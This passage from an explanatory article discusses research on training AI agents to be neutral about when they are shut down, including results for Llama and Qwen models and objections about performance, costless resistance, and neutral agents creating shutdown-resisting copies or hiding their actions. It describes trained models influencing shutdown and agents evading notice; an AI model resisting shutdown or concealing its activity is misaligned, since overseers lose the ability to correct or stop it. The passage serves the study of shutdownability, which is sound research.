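Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved the score at both lengths. Qwen did not make this mistake.

### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad argues that neutrality reduces performance too much, because there are often good reasons to prefer a longer run. If the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 100, a policy that chooses between them with equal probability collects 50.5 coins on average, yet its usefulness score is a perfect 1. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, although with two lengths the agent always collects at least half of the best total on average.

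Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They argue that in realistic settings, where episode lengths are uncertain, a neutral agent would act as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown, and would still pursue its goals well. They have not yet tested this.

Resistance is a harder problem when it has no downside for the agent. In that case, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent about influencing shutdown, as the theory predicts, so it would often do so. The proposal therefore depends on the assumption that resistance always has a downside, such as taking time or effort from the task.

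Neutrality could also be as hard to instil reliably as good goals. Thornley and colleagues expect it to be easier, because a program can measure the length of a run exactly, while good behaviour is hard to define and reward. They plan to test this too.

A neutral agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. POST alone does not rule this out, according to the reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. However, the easiest way for an agent to make another is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. A neutral agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to delay its shutdown by hiding what it was doing, so people would have a better chance of noticing. These points are less reassuring if the agent can use an existing system that was never trained to be neutral.
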